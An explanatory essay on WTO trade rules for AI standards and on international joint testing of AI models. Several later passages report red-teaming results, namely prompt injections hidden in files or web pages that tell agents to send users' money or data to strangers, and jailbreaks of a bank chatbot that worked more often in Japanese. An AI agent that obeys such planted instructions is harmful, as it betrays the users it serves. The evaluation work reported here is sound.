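Article 2 covers technical regulations. A government may not treat imported products worse than similar domestic ones, or favour one foreign country's products over another's. It may choose how much protection it wants, but under Article 2.2 its regulations may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting health, safety or the environment, preventing deception or safeguarding national security. For example, banning a toy that contains magnets restricts trade more than necessary if a warning label would protect children just as well, but a ban may be necessary if children would still swallow the magnets despite the label.

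Under Article 2.4, if a relevant international standard exists, a government must use it as a basis for its regulation. It need not do so if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aim, for instance because of the climate or a technological problem. Wijkstrom and McDaniels (2013), writing as WTO staff, point out that governments still have some freedom in which standard they choose and how they use it, and that countries have argued about that freedom in committees and in disputes.

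Under Article 2.5, WTO judges presume that a regulation does not restrict trade unnecessarily if it pursues one of the aims named in Article 2.2 and follows a relevant international standard, unless another country proves otherwise. This presumption protects governments, unlike the EU's presumption of conformity, which protects manufacturers. According to *From transparency to standards*, by the Brazilian trade lawyer Azevedo (2025), a WTO panel ruled in a dispute over Australia's plain tobacco packaging that a regulation does not qualify if it only adopts parts of a standard or draws inspiration from it.

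Article 5 applies similar rules to conformity assessment. The checks must not be stricter than the importing country needs for "adequate confidence" that products comply. Ko (2026), in *Legal Challenges and Implications of the EU AI Act*, explains that WTO rulings tie the strictness of the checks to the danger from a product that fails to comply. A medical device can therefore need more checking than an ordinary toy. If a maker's own declaration gives enough confidence in the toy, compulsory factory visits are too strict. Governments must also work quickly, ask only for the information they need, protect trade secrets and use suitable international guides where they exist. Under Article 6, they must accept foreign test results where they can.

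### Sardines and dolphins

The agreement doesn't list the organisations whose standards count. Two disputes have done much to settle the question.

In the first case, *EC–Sardines* (2002), Peru challenged a European law that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, found mainly in European waters. Peru exported a related fish from the Pacific. Codex Alimentarius, a food standards programme run by two UN agencies, had a standard that allowed such fish to be sold under names like "Pacific sardines". The EU argued that this would confuse shoppers. The Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court, ruled that a standard is *ineffective* if it would not achieve the government's aim, and *inappropriate* if it is not suited to that aim. Peru had to prove that the Codex standard was neither, and it did. Because the European law contradicted the standard, the EU could not claim to have based the law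 on it. The judges also ruled that an international standard can count even if the standards body did not adopt it by consensus.

The second dispute, *US–Tuna II* (2012), concerned the "dolphin-safe" label on canned tuna. The United States refused the label to tuna caught by encircling dolphins with nets, as Mexican boats often did. Mexico relied on the definition in an international dolphin agreement, which allowed the label if no dolphin had died or suffered serious injury. The Appellate Body ruled that this definition was not a relevant international standard, because a new country could join the agreement only if all existing members agreed to invite it. Azevedo explains that a body counts as open if the invitation follows automatically once a country asks to join. The ruling on this point did not depend on which definition saved more dolphins.

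They took the test of openness from six principles for international standards, which the WTO's TBT Committee adopted in 2000 and which Locks summarises:

| Principle | What a standards body should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish its plans and drafts, and leave enough time for comments |
| Openness | Let all WTO members take part at every stage |
| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no country, region or supplier, and seek agreement |
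| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulatory needs, markets and science, and set performance requirements |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating the work of other international bodies |
| Development dimension | Help developing countries take part, and consider their constraints |

Only the fourth principle mentions science, and it doesn't require proof that a standard prevents harm. A standard's status in trade law therefore depends mainly on how a committee made it. If ISO had adopted California's old sofa test, governments writing rules on furniture fires would have had to use it as a basis or justify their refusal. A government could have cited the burning chairs as evidence that the test was ineffective, but the test would already have had its status, and its critics would have had to find that evidence. A university's AI benchmark would have no special status, even if it had a proven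 link to injuries.

By the same reasoning, ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's standard for managing AI, has a good claim to be an international standard, because ISO is open to standards bodies from around the world. EN 18286 does not, because full membership of CEN and CENELEC is limited to European bodies. If another country challenged the EU for preferring its own standard, the EU could reply that ISO/IEC 42001 is inappropriate for its aim, because that standard deals mainly with risks to the organisation, while the AI Act deals mainly with risks to people. This is a good argument about what the standard is for, not about how well either text works.

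A committee can also be open to all countries even if few take part. Azevedo notes that SC 42, the international committee on AI, has few members from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia. A government in one of those regions may have to justify departing from a test that nobody from its country helped to write.

### Why food is different

Rules against pests, diseases and contaminants in food fall under a separate WTO agreement on *sanitary and phytosanitary* measures (SPS), not the TBT Agreement. The SPS Agreement requires governments to base these rules on scientific principles and a risk assessment. It also names the bodies whose standards count as international, including Codex for food. A country that wants more protection than an international standard provides must justify this scientifically. If the evidence is insufficient, it may act provisionally while it seeks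 more. The TBT Agreement lists scientific information among the things to consider when judging risks, but it does not require a risk assessment.

The EU lost a case on this point in 1998. It had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the Appellate Body ruled that it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. Procedure also mattered. Codex had adopted residue limits for some of the hormones in 1995 by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. Four more votes against would have blocked the limits, and the EU would not have had to justify departing from them. Unlike SC 42, Codex had a separate scientific committee, which had estimated how much of each substance a person could safely eat.

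A similar duty for AI would make it hard to defend an AI rule like California's sofa test. It would also make it hard for a government to act early, because developers hold most of the data on how people use new models and what goes wrong. Many AI rules would have to be provisional, which might suit them if somebody collected the missing evidence.

### A safety test in Thai

Suppose ISO has published its planned method for testing chatbots, and Thailand then requires its own test. A chatbot sold to the public, whether inside a toy or online, must answer 2,000 prompts in Thai and give no more than 10 unsafe answers. A laboratory in Bangkok must run the test. A Canadian company that makes a talking toy bear complains, and the Canadian government takes up its case.

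Canada would argue that ISO's method is a relevant international standard and that Thailand should have used it. The bear has already passed a test under that method in English. Canada would also argue that the rule favours Thai companies in practice, because they have more Thai data and can prepare more easily. It would add that requiring a test in Bangkok is stricter than necessary, because a laboratory in Toronto could run the same prompts.

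Thailand would answer that it did use ISO's method as a basis. The proposal for that method leaves out specific figures, such as the minimum number of prompts, so Thailand has filled gaps without contradicting it. If Canada means that English results should be enough, the method is ineffective for protecting Thai children. Suppose Thailand ran a pilot in which one model passed in English, with 4 unsafe answers to 2,000 prompts, but failed badly on the same prompts in Thai, with 60 unsafe answers.

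Thailand should win on the language. As in the sardines case, the complaining country has the burden of proof, so Canada must show that the international method would achieve Thailand's aim. The pilot makes that difficult. Trade law did not require Thailand to run the pilot, but without it Thailand's argument would rest on a plausible guess. Canada also can't object just because it would have accepted 20 unsafe answers, since Thailand may choose its own level of protection. Canada would have to propose a less trade-restrictive way to reach that level.

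Canada has the better case on the laboratory, because Thailand could send the prompts to a competent foreign laboratory and ask for the full record of answers. Thailand might reply that sharing secret prompts would make leaks more likely. That is a serious objection, but Thailand would have to explain why a laboratory in Toronto would be less trustworthy than one in Bangkok.

The two governments might never get a final ruling. The Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a country that loses before a panel can often avoid the result by appealing. The governments would more likely settle the matter in talks.

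### The bear is a good, but the chatbot may be a service

The TBT Agreement covers only goods, such as the Canadian toy in the example so far. If a parent in Chiang Mai opens the same chatbot in a browser, only data crosses the border, and the company looks more like a supplier of a service. Services are covered by a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services.

That treaty requires less of Thailand. Many of its duties, including equal treatment of foreign suppliers, apply only to the kinds of service a country has listed. WTO judges may consider international standards when they examine some rules on services, but governments have no general duty to base their rules on them. Thailand might therefore have to defend its test for the bear under one treaty but have much more freedom with the website under the other, even though both products run on the same model and are tested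 with the same 2,000 prompts.

One law can fall under both treaties, as the Appellate Body said in 1997 in a case about magazines, which are goods that also carry advertising services. Ko, an official in South Korea's trade ministry writing in a personal capacity, sees a practical problem in this. The TBT Agreement requires governments to announce many draft regulations so that other countries can comment. If the agreement covers only the physical part of an AI product, a government might announce the rule for the bear's hardware but not the rule for its conversation, which is the one other countries need to see.

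It is also unclear whether laws like the EU's AI Act are technical regulations in the WTO's sense. Such a regulation has to apply to identifiable products, set out their characteristics and be compulsory. Marta Soprana, whom Azevedo cites, thinks the Act meets all three conditions. Azevedo is less sure, because much of the Act concerns how companies develop AI, and WTO judges have required production methods to be sufficiently connected to a product's characteristics. But a panel in a palm oil dispute accepted that being "renewable" can be a characteristic of a fuel. By the same logic, being "high-risk" might be a characteristic of a hiring tool.

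The answer may differ from one duty to another. A rule that a system must log its decisions describes a feature of the product, while a rule that its maker must have a quality management system mostly describes the company. Since most AI standards are process standards, much of their content could be borderline under the agreement or fall outside it.

*Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* (Lim, 2021) gives examples of older rules on 3D printers that had less to do with the safety of the machines than with people printing weapons on them. Governments still announced those rules under the TBT Agreement. The agreement can therefore cover a rule that addresses misuse, as long as the rule applies to a product.

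### Products that change after the test

The rules on conformity assessment also assume that a product stays the same. Ko argues that they were written for goods that a laboratory tests once against fixed specifications, whereas an AI system can behave differently after it goes on sale. If a government lets a certificate stay valid after every change, it loses the "adequate confidence" that the assessment was supposed to give. But if it demands a new assessment after each minor update, other countries can object that the requirement is stricter than necessary.

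The AI Act's exemption for changes planned in advance is meant to avoid both problems. Ko doubts that providers can predict how a system that keeps learning will change. That doubt is reasonable, but many AI products don't learn on their own after sale. They change when the developer releases a new version, and a regulator can require a test of each one. The maker of the stroke program in an earlier example could retest each release on the same kinds of scan, and another country would find it hard to call this excessive. The dilemma remains for general-purpose models because their uses are open-ended.

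Ko finds a similar difficulty in the duty to announce rules early. A government that wants to regulate a changing technology may not yet know the details of the test, so it can publish only general criteria. Foreign companies then learn that a system must be "appropriately accurate" but not which test to prepare for. Secret test questions would add to this problem.

### When a regulator asks for the code

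Newer trade agreements contain clauses on *source code*, the instructions that programmers write. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars governments from demanding access to source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for selling software. Companies wanted this protection because a government could pass their code to a local competitor.

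An exception lets a regulator or court demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, if it guards the code against unauthorised disclosure. A safety agency could therefore demand a robot's code after the robot injured someone. It might not be able to demand the code of every robot before sale, because routine certification may not count as a specific inspection. Under the trade agreement between the EU and Britain, however, the general exceptions, such as protecting human health, can apply to measures that are part of a certification procedure.

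For large AI models, these clauses may matter less than they seem. A model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training, which are not source code in the usual sense. Most tests don't need access to these numbers, since the tester only sends prompts and reads replies. Access matters for closer examination, such as weakening the internal signals that a model associates with fake situations.

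Under the AI Act, an outside assessor can sometimes get access to the trained model. Ko warns that this could conflict with the duty to protect trade secrets, and that it may achieve little because nobody can read the reasons for a decision from the model's parameters. The Act partly addresses the first objection by allowing such access only when other reasonable means have failed. The second objection is right about today's methods, but a trade clause that permanently barred access would also prevent assessors from using better methods developed later.

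Governments have not agreed on a worldwide rule. WTO negotiators left source code, among other subjects, out of a 2024 text on electronic commerce after the United States withdrew its support for such provisions. Clauses about AI itself are mostly softer. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) cites a database that listed five agreements with provisions on AI, most of which only encourage cooperation. The agreement between Britain and Singapore goes furthest, covering technical standards, the transparency of algorithms and joint testing.

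### Five hundred notifications

Governments must notify the WTO of a draft regulation if it could significantly affect trade and does not follow an international standard. Other members can then comment before the draft becomes law. If a member isn't satisfied with the reply to its comments, it can raise a *specific trade concern* in the TBT Committee, where all members can discuss it.

Azevedo estimates that by June 2025 WTO members had notified more than 500 measures on digital products and raised about 50 concerns about such products. These figures include drones, mobile networks, connected appliances and medical software, so they don't show how much of the activity concerned AI. She sorted the results of a keyword search by hand and warns that the count may be imprecise. Still, about 10 concerns per 100 notifications is a high rate. For all products, WTO figures up to November 2024 show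 846 concerns and 56,314 notifications, or about 1.5 per 100, and only 11 disputes.

The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, including the parts on AI not built into any physical product. In March 2022, China objected that the definition of AI was too broad and asked the EU to remove a rule giving authorities access to source code. The EU replied that its definition drew on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, and was meant to cover future technology. It said authorities needed source code to check high-risk systems and would have to give reasons for requesting it. In later meetings, China also questioned the conformity assessment procedures and the size of the penalties.

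Ko reports that China also objected to the draft's requirement that training data be "free of errors and complete", calling it unrealistic for machine learning. The final law requires this only "to the best extent possible". Critics in Europe had made the same complaint, so the change can't be credited to China alone. It also didn't necessarily weaken safety. Nobody can check millions of documents for every error, and a rule that no company can meet does little to help an inspector tell careful companies from careless ones.

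Lim thinks early notification helps regulators get useful comments while they can still change a draft. Azevedo is less impressed by the discussions. In the minutes, members raise important questions but don't examine them in depth or propose technical solutions, and governments often settle the concerns between themselves, with little public record. The committee is also a forum for governments. A company whose exports are at risk can ask its trade ministry to speak for it, but there is no obvious equivalent for a job applicant in Belgium.

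### Cheaper trade and weaker protection

Besides satisfying WTO rules, a shared standard can help companies check each other's work. In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, the American law professor Yoo (2026) calls standards "enabling infrastructure" for a market in which several companies build one product. One supplies data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth sells it to the public. Each has to know what the others have done and be able to check it. If 50 toymakers each agreed a separate test with each of 10 model developers, they would need 500 agreements. With a common method, each developer could test once and send every toymaker the same report.

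Business groups make a similar argument about governments. *AI governance and standards* (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce, warns that national technical requirements raise costs, especially for firms that sell in many countries. The chamber wants lawmakers to refer to international standards, or even to treat compliance with a standard as compliance with the law. It also wants regional standards to be identical to ISO's wherever possible, and describes Europe's separate AI standards as a possible cause of fragmentation.

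A standard does bring these savings when it covers a test method or a report format. The proposal to treat compliance as enough is harder to accept, because ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets no limit on how unfair a hiring tool may be. The International Chamber of Commerce itself says that standards are no substitute for governments and often come from the needs of the technology's developers and users, not regulators.

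Yoo asks for much more than a management system. He thinks a good standard would contain performance requirements, information about training data, testing methods, protection against attacks and an acceptable level of risk. He would set that level by comparing the system with the real alternative, which for a driverless car is a competent human driver, not a world without accidents. He expects each industry to need its own standards. Because most of the standards he argues for don't exist yet, his essay is a poor reason to give the existing ones more legal force.

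Yoo also expects the market to reward safety, since companies want reliable components and the seller of the final product bears most of the liability. This incentive works best when the customer is the person who gets hurt. An employer may be happy with a hiring tool that wrongly rejects good applicants, because the employer never finds out how well they would have worked. Yoo concedes that standards can suffer from industry capture, races to the bottom and trade wars, but replies that government rules can too.

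The beef dispute suggests that a rich economy can resist trade pressure to weaken its rules. After losing, the EU kept its ban, and in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States and Canada to impose retaliatory tariffs on European goods. The American share alone covered $116.8 million of trade a year. The two sides later settled on a larger import quota for beef from untreated cattle. A small country that depends on one large export market might have given up much sooner.

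Most of the pressure never reaches a court. Locks cites a preliminary WTO study in which concerns about cybersecurity rules involved imports worth $159 billion on average. An official who copies an international standard gets a legal presumption in the rule's favor, while one who writes a stricter rule has to notify the WTO, answer questions from larger countries and perhaps explain to colleagues why an export deal is in trouble. Even a well-founded rule may not seem worth that effort.

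For now, governments have considerable freedom because AI standards have gaps. A country that adds a pass mark to an ISO method without one doesn't contradict the standard, whereas the European sardine law contradicted a specific rule. But if a committee agreed on a lenient limit, any government that wanted a stricter one would have to defend the difference, even if the committee had never shown that its limit kept anyone safe.

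## How countries accept each other's test results

Under WTO rules, governments should accept foreign test results where they can, but officials need a reason to trust figures from a laboratory they have never seen. Governments and testing bodies have spent decades building that trust for ordinary products, such as electrical goods.

### How a kettle's test report travels

Suppose a laboratory in Guangzhou tests a new kettle for *leakage current*, the small current that could flow through somebody who touches the metal casing. The limit is 0.75 milliamperes, and the laboratory's meter shows 0.60. An Australian certifier can rely on that figure only if it trusts the meter. A technician *calibrates* the meter by comparing it with a more accurate instrument and recording the error. That instrument was calibrated against a still more accurate one, and the chain ends at a national measurement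 institute, such as NIST in the United States. The national institutes compare their references with one another, so a milliampere is the same in Guangzhou and Sydney.

A technician can get a wrong result from a good meter by connecting it wrongly. *Accreditation* is formal recognition that a laboratory is competent to do a particular kind of test. Assessors from an accreditation body visit the laboratory, watch the staff work and check the calibration records, usually following the standard ISO/IEC 17025. The body accredits the laboratory only for named tests, so a laboratory accredited to test kettles isn't automatically accredited to test child seats. Accreditation bodies in different countries also assess each other.

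Laboratories have to show that they get the right answer, too. In a comparison test, an organiser sends the same item, or identical samples, to several laboratories and compares each result with a reference value. One common score is

$$E_n=\frac{x_{\text{lab}}-x_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{U_{\text{lab}}^2+U_{\text{ref}}^2}}$$

where each *x* is a result and each *U* is the margin within which the laboratory is 95 percent confident that the true value lies. A score between −1 and 1 is acceptable. If the Guangzhou laboratory reports 0.60 ± 0.04 milliamperes and the reference value is 0.53 ± 0.03, the score is 0.07 divided by 0.05, or 1.4. The laboratory fails, although both figures are below the limit for kettles, because its error was larger than it thought possible.

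The last step is an agreement to accept the paperwork. For electrical goods, the IEC runs the CB Scheme, in which more than 50 countries take part. The laboratory tests the kettle to the IEC's standard, and a certification body that belongs to the scheme issues a certificate with the full test report. The manufacturer takes both to a certification body in Australia, which checks any declared national differences, such as the plug and the mains voltage, and can then certify the kettle without repeating the other tests. The certificate isn't a worldwide licence to sell, since each country keeps its own laws and marks and can still order a dangerous kettle withdrawn from sale.

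Countries' acceptance of each other's test results depends on a shared test. If China and Australia measured leakage current in different ways, accreditation would show only that each laboratory was good at its own method.

### Two treaties for cars

The world has two main treaties on car regulation, and only one of them requires countries to accept each other's approvals. People who propose testing AI like cars often assume there is a single system.

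Under the United Nations' 1958 Agreement, a country that applies a UN vehicle regulation must accept approvals that other members have granted under that regulation. If the German authority approves a headlamp, Japan accepts it without retesting it. Members include the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Each member chooses which regulations to apply, so members don't always have to accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China have not joined.

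The American system doesn't fit the treaty, because American carmakers certify their own cars. NHTSA issues no approvals that other countries could recognise, and a European approval does not count as certification under American law. A second treaty, the 1998 Agreement, therefore lets countries with different systems write *global technical regulations* together. A country that votes for a regulation has to start its own procedure for adopting it, but may change the text or decide not to adopt it. It also does not have to accept anyone else's test results.

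That makes progress slow. In 2008, countries agreed a global regulation on protecting pedestrians, with tests that fire a model of a human head at the car's bonnet. NHTSA didn't propose an American version until September 2024, with changes to suit the larger vehicles that Americans drive.

A manufacturer that sells the same car model in the United States and Europe may therefore have to build and test two versions. The American version must protect crash-test dummies that aren't wearing seat belts, which European rules don't require. It also needs side marker lamps, and its rear indicators may be red instead of the amber required in Europe.

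Some of these differences survive because neither side can easily show that its rule is better. In 2015, researchers at the University of Michigan and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden compared injuries in real crashes. Cars built to European rules protected people better in front and side crashes, and cars built to American rules did better in rollovers. A regulator who accepted the other side's cars would have accepted more risk in some crashes and less in others. Changing the rules instead would make manufacturers redesign cars that already comply at home, and would mostly benefit exporters.

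Politicians can also agree to accept foreign cars even if the two countries' crash tests are not equivalent. Such a deal can open a market quickly. South Korea let American manufacturers sell a quota of cars that met only American safety rules, and in August 2025 the United States and the EU declared that they intended to recognise each other's car standards.

### Three joint tests of AI models

The nearest AI equivalent to a comparison between laboratories comes from a network of government institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens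 AI measurement and evaluation*.

The network has published three joint exercises:

| Date | Models | Languages | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one of the tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | 10 | Privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, resistance to attempts to get around safeguards; also hacking, on Mistral Large |
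| July 2025 | Two unnamed models as agents, and two others for hacking | 9 | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |

The pilot came closest to the kettle comparison, because the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the same model on the same public questions. Their results still differed, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. On the mathematics questions, Singapore first got 89.9 percent, while the Americans got 96.4. The teams exchanged code, read the model's replies together, and traced the gap to how their programs picked the answer out of a reply and how long a reply they allowed. If a program cuts the reply off before the final number, it marks a correct calculation as wrong. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's result rose to 96.2 percent, while Britain's was 94.8.

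The reading test produced a larger gap, and this time nobody had made a mistake. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, and Singapore also showed it four solved examples:

| Institute | Mathematics, after corrections (%) | Reading comprehension (F1 score, %) |
|---|---|---|
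| Singapore | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The margins appear to be standard errors, which need doubling to give 95 percent confidence. By the kettle laboratory's formula, the British and American mathematics results then score about 1.0, right at the limit. Their reading results score

$$E_n=\frac{82.7-73.3}{\sqrt{0.6^2+0.8^2}}=9.4$$

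which is more than nine times the limit. The margins are generous, too, because they mainly allow for luck in which questions a benchmark contains, and all three teams used the same questions. But the score doesn't show that any team was incompetent. Nobody had fixed the instructions, so in effect they had carried out different tests under one name.

In the second exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages itself, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, an AI model judged the replies, and native speakers then judged them too. Having Singapore run the tests removed most of the differences between teams, but it also meant that one institute produced most of the results and the others helped interpret them. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin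 and Japanese on their own systems.

The third exercise, which the institutes say is their largest so far, tested agents. In each language an agent received 156 tasks with simulated tools. In some tasks the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the harmful request, or if it ignored the hidden instruction and carried on with the user's task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 percent for the larger model and 23 percent for the smaller one.

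The institutes wanted to learn how to test, and no government promised to accept another's result. Neither figure is a judgement on a product, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against taking the second exercise's results as a sign that a model is safe to release. The institutes concluded that teams should agree on methods in advance, run tests several times, write more detailed marking criteria and keep people involved in the marking.

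The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since turned to written guidance. It completed its first agreed document at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) advises independent testers on running existing automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It doesn't cover red teaming, most of the special problems of testing agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* describes a smaller follow-up that Singapore's institute ran with one partner, on agents that leak data during innocent tasks. But in November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, found no joint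 exercise by the network later than the one from July 2025.

### No accredited laboratories and no reference model

An accreditation assessor needs an agreed method to check a laboratory against. For AI, NIST says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". An assessor could already check whether a laboratory keeps good records and protects its data, but not whether it measures a chatbot's safety correctly, because nobody has agreed on what a correct result is.

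The organisers of a comparison could help by choosing a reference model that anyone can download, such as the Llama model from the pilot, and keeping one version of it for years. In one respect this is easier than with kettles, because every laboratory can have an exact copy. But the pilot also showed that laboratories starting from the same copy can get different answers if they compress the model differently to save memory or run it on different hardware.

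The AI judges also need a reference. In the second exercise, native speakers marked hundreds of replies in their own languages. Laboratories could use a collection like that to check their judges, much as they use known weights to check a scale. A laboratory would run its judge on the marked replies, report how often the judge disagreed with people, and correct for the error. The network's guidance already advises testers to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample.

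### Prompts, tools and judges

Japan's results show that the choice of judge can change whether a model passes a test. The Japanese team checked 400 replies from one model by hand and found 81 unacceptable. The AI judge caught only 41 of those, though it flagged no acceptable replies. If the limit were 15 percent unacceptable replies, the model would pass by the AI judge's count (about 10 percent) and fail by the human count (about 20 percent).

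The gap was often wider for agents. One AI judge disagreed with people in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judges classified the request as harmless. They also tended to be too lenient when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question.

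Faulty test environments can also distort results. In the third exercise, four of ten attempts at one hacking task failed because the instructions referred the agent to a file called "encrypt.txt" when it was actually named "encrypt.py". A keyword search found possible environment faults in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. A laboratory that repaired these faults might rate the same model as more dangerous than a laboratory that didn't.

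Other settings mattered less than the institutes had expected. Seah and colleagues found no significant change in success at hacking when the teams reworded the agents' instructions or took away a tool. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million *tokens* (pieces of words), solved almost no extra tasks. Raising the *temperature*, which controls the randomness of a model's output, worsened the performance of one of the two models, though Seah and colleagues name one model in their analysis and the other in their conclusions. The choice of benchmark made by far the biggest difference. If this holds for stronger models, a shared method could specify a few important settings and let the laboratory choose the rest.

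But a laboratory that wants to know the most a model can do should find the prompts that suit that model, as the Americans did in the reading test. Under the network's guidance, testers should always mark different models' replies in the same way, but may vary the prompts when they want to discover a model's full ability. A certifier abroad would then need to know whether the laboratory had that aim.

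### Languages, laws and manners

Changing a kettle's plug for another country alters only a small part of the product, but changing a chatbot's language affects most of what it does. The Japanese team tried to make the two models break their instructions, for example by asking a bank's chatbot for another customer's balance. Against one model, 63.7 percent of the attempts succeeded in Japanese but only 26.3 percent in English. A Japanese bank would have learned little about its risk from a certificate issued by a laboratory that tested in English.

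A low score for harm can also be misleading. In the third exercise, hidden malicious instructions succeeded less often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that examined the Farsi results thinks this was because the models were worse at following Farsi instructions, not because they were more careful. It expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. A low score would therefore be a poor reason to certify a talking bear for an Iranian family in Toronto if the bear scored low only because it understood Farsi badly.

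Even a perfectly translated prompt can test something different in another country, because laws differ. One prompt tried to get a model to misuse the work of the poet T. S. Eliot. The Canadian team pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, 50 years after his death, so the prompt was useless there for testing whether the model respects copyright. In Britain, *The Waste Land* remains under copyright until the end of 2035, so an answer that is harmless in Canada could break the law there.

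People also disagree about what model behavior is acceptable. When asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, one model gave similar answers in English and French. The English reviewer thought the answer was too vague to help a criminal, but the French reviewer thought it was detailed enough to do so. During the agent tests, reviewers debated whether it is acceptable to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models often avoided refusing directly, which the reviewers attributed to politeness. A test that counts only direct refusals would mark these indirect ones as failures.

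Clearer marking instructions can settle some of these disputes, such as when reviewers forget to say how much detail counts as help, but not those that come from differences in law or values. To handle those differences, an AI agreement would need something like the CB Scheme's list of national differences. In some fields, such as political speech, that list might be longer than the shared test.

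### Tests that states keep secret

Governments can't share every test openly. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains knowledge that a terrorist could use, and a good hacking test may describe flaws that nobody has fixed. These risks remain even if the models never see the questions. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but UK AISI explains that the institute would withhold sensitive data and details of successful attacks.

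A foreign certifier can read the whole test report for a kettle, but it may see only the verdict of a secret test of an AI model's weapons-related capabilities, so it has to trust the laboratory much more. That trust usually comes from accreditation and from comparisons between laboratories, both of which are harder to arrange for a secret test. An accreditation assessor would need a security clearance to watch the test, and a comparison would require sending the secret questions abroad.

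Close partners can share some tests. In the second exercise, France contributed an internal hacking benchmark, Japan and South Korea supplied translations of the hacking tests, and Britain ran them. These governments already cooperate and the exercise involved one internal benchmark, so it doesn't show that France would have shared that benchmark with China, or that Britain would share its most sensitive weapons tests with every member of the network.

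### Who runs the models

A country that cannot run a test itself is unlikely to find out when somebody else's result is wrong. Adan and colleagues reviewed the roles of all ten members in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya translated and marked replies in Kiswahili, and wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise. The reports do not record Kenya running a model in any exercise.

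The documents don't record Canada running one either, so national wealth isn't the whole explanation. They can't show whether either country wanted a larger role. In the third exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Yet India has no institute in the network, and Kenya could mark the Kiswahili replies but had no documented control over the judges.

Adan and colleagues also found that all 12 African AI testing projects they looked at ran on temporary resources. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, relied on five short-term sources of computing. Running a test once is not enough for a certificate, because somebody has to repeat it when the model changes. Hardware is not always the obstacle, though. One study of ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries needed only one consumer graphics card, but researchers elsewhere designed and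 ran the analysis. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise have direct access to the models and lead at least one part.

### Rival aims

Governments also want different things from AI standards. The American AI Action Plan, from July 2025, treats them as a means of influence. The administration wants to export American chips, models and standards together to friendly countries, and to use its position in international bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter China. It believes that too many international efforts have produced burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for surveillance. NIST (2026) says that its AI centre, CAISI, will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network while promoting high-quality measurement.

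The ARC Prize Foundation has warned that China could come to lead in making AI benchmarks. Whoever writes a widely used benchmark influences what developers try to improve. The foundation makes benchmarks itself, so it would gain if governments acted on its warning.

China's government directs its standards work more closely than the American government does. Ministries organise the companies and experts who write the standards (Kerry 2024, *Small Yards, Big Tents*, Brookings Institution). China wants a larger part in ISO and other international bodies, and it is also building its own alliances through Belt and Road investments and the BRICS group. The AI governance initiative it announced in October 2023 calls for standards "based on broad consensus", which would suit a country that thinks others wrote the existing rules. Kerry reports that people who work with Chinese delegates in standards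 bodies often find them constructive, and that attempts to manipulate the process have mostly failed because committees reject weak proposals. He advises the United States and Europe not to overreact.

Europe wants standards to serve its law, so it wrote its own quality management standard because ISO's did not fit the AI Act. EU officials see this as consistency, but it looks like more paperwork to exporters. Kerry worries that the European Commission will weaken the consensus system if it writes specifications itself whenever it finds a standard inadequate. However, Europeans are well represented in that system, since EU countries hold most of the secretariat positions in ISO and the IEC.

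Singapore has proposed ISO's planned standard for testing chatbots, and the network's multilingual tests ran on Moonshot, Singapore's open-source toolkit. Singapore is small and depends on trade, so it benefits when other countries accept tests done there. If ISO adopts methods close to those Singapore already uses, Singaporean laboratories will also have a head start.

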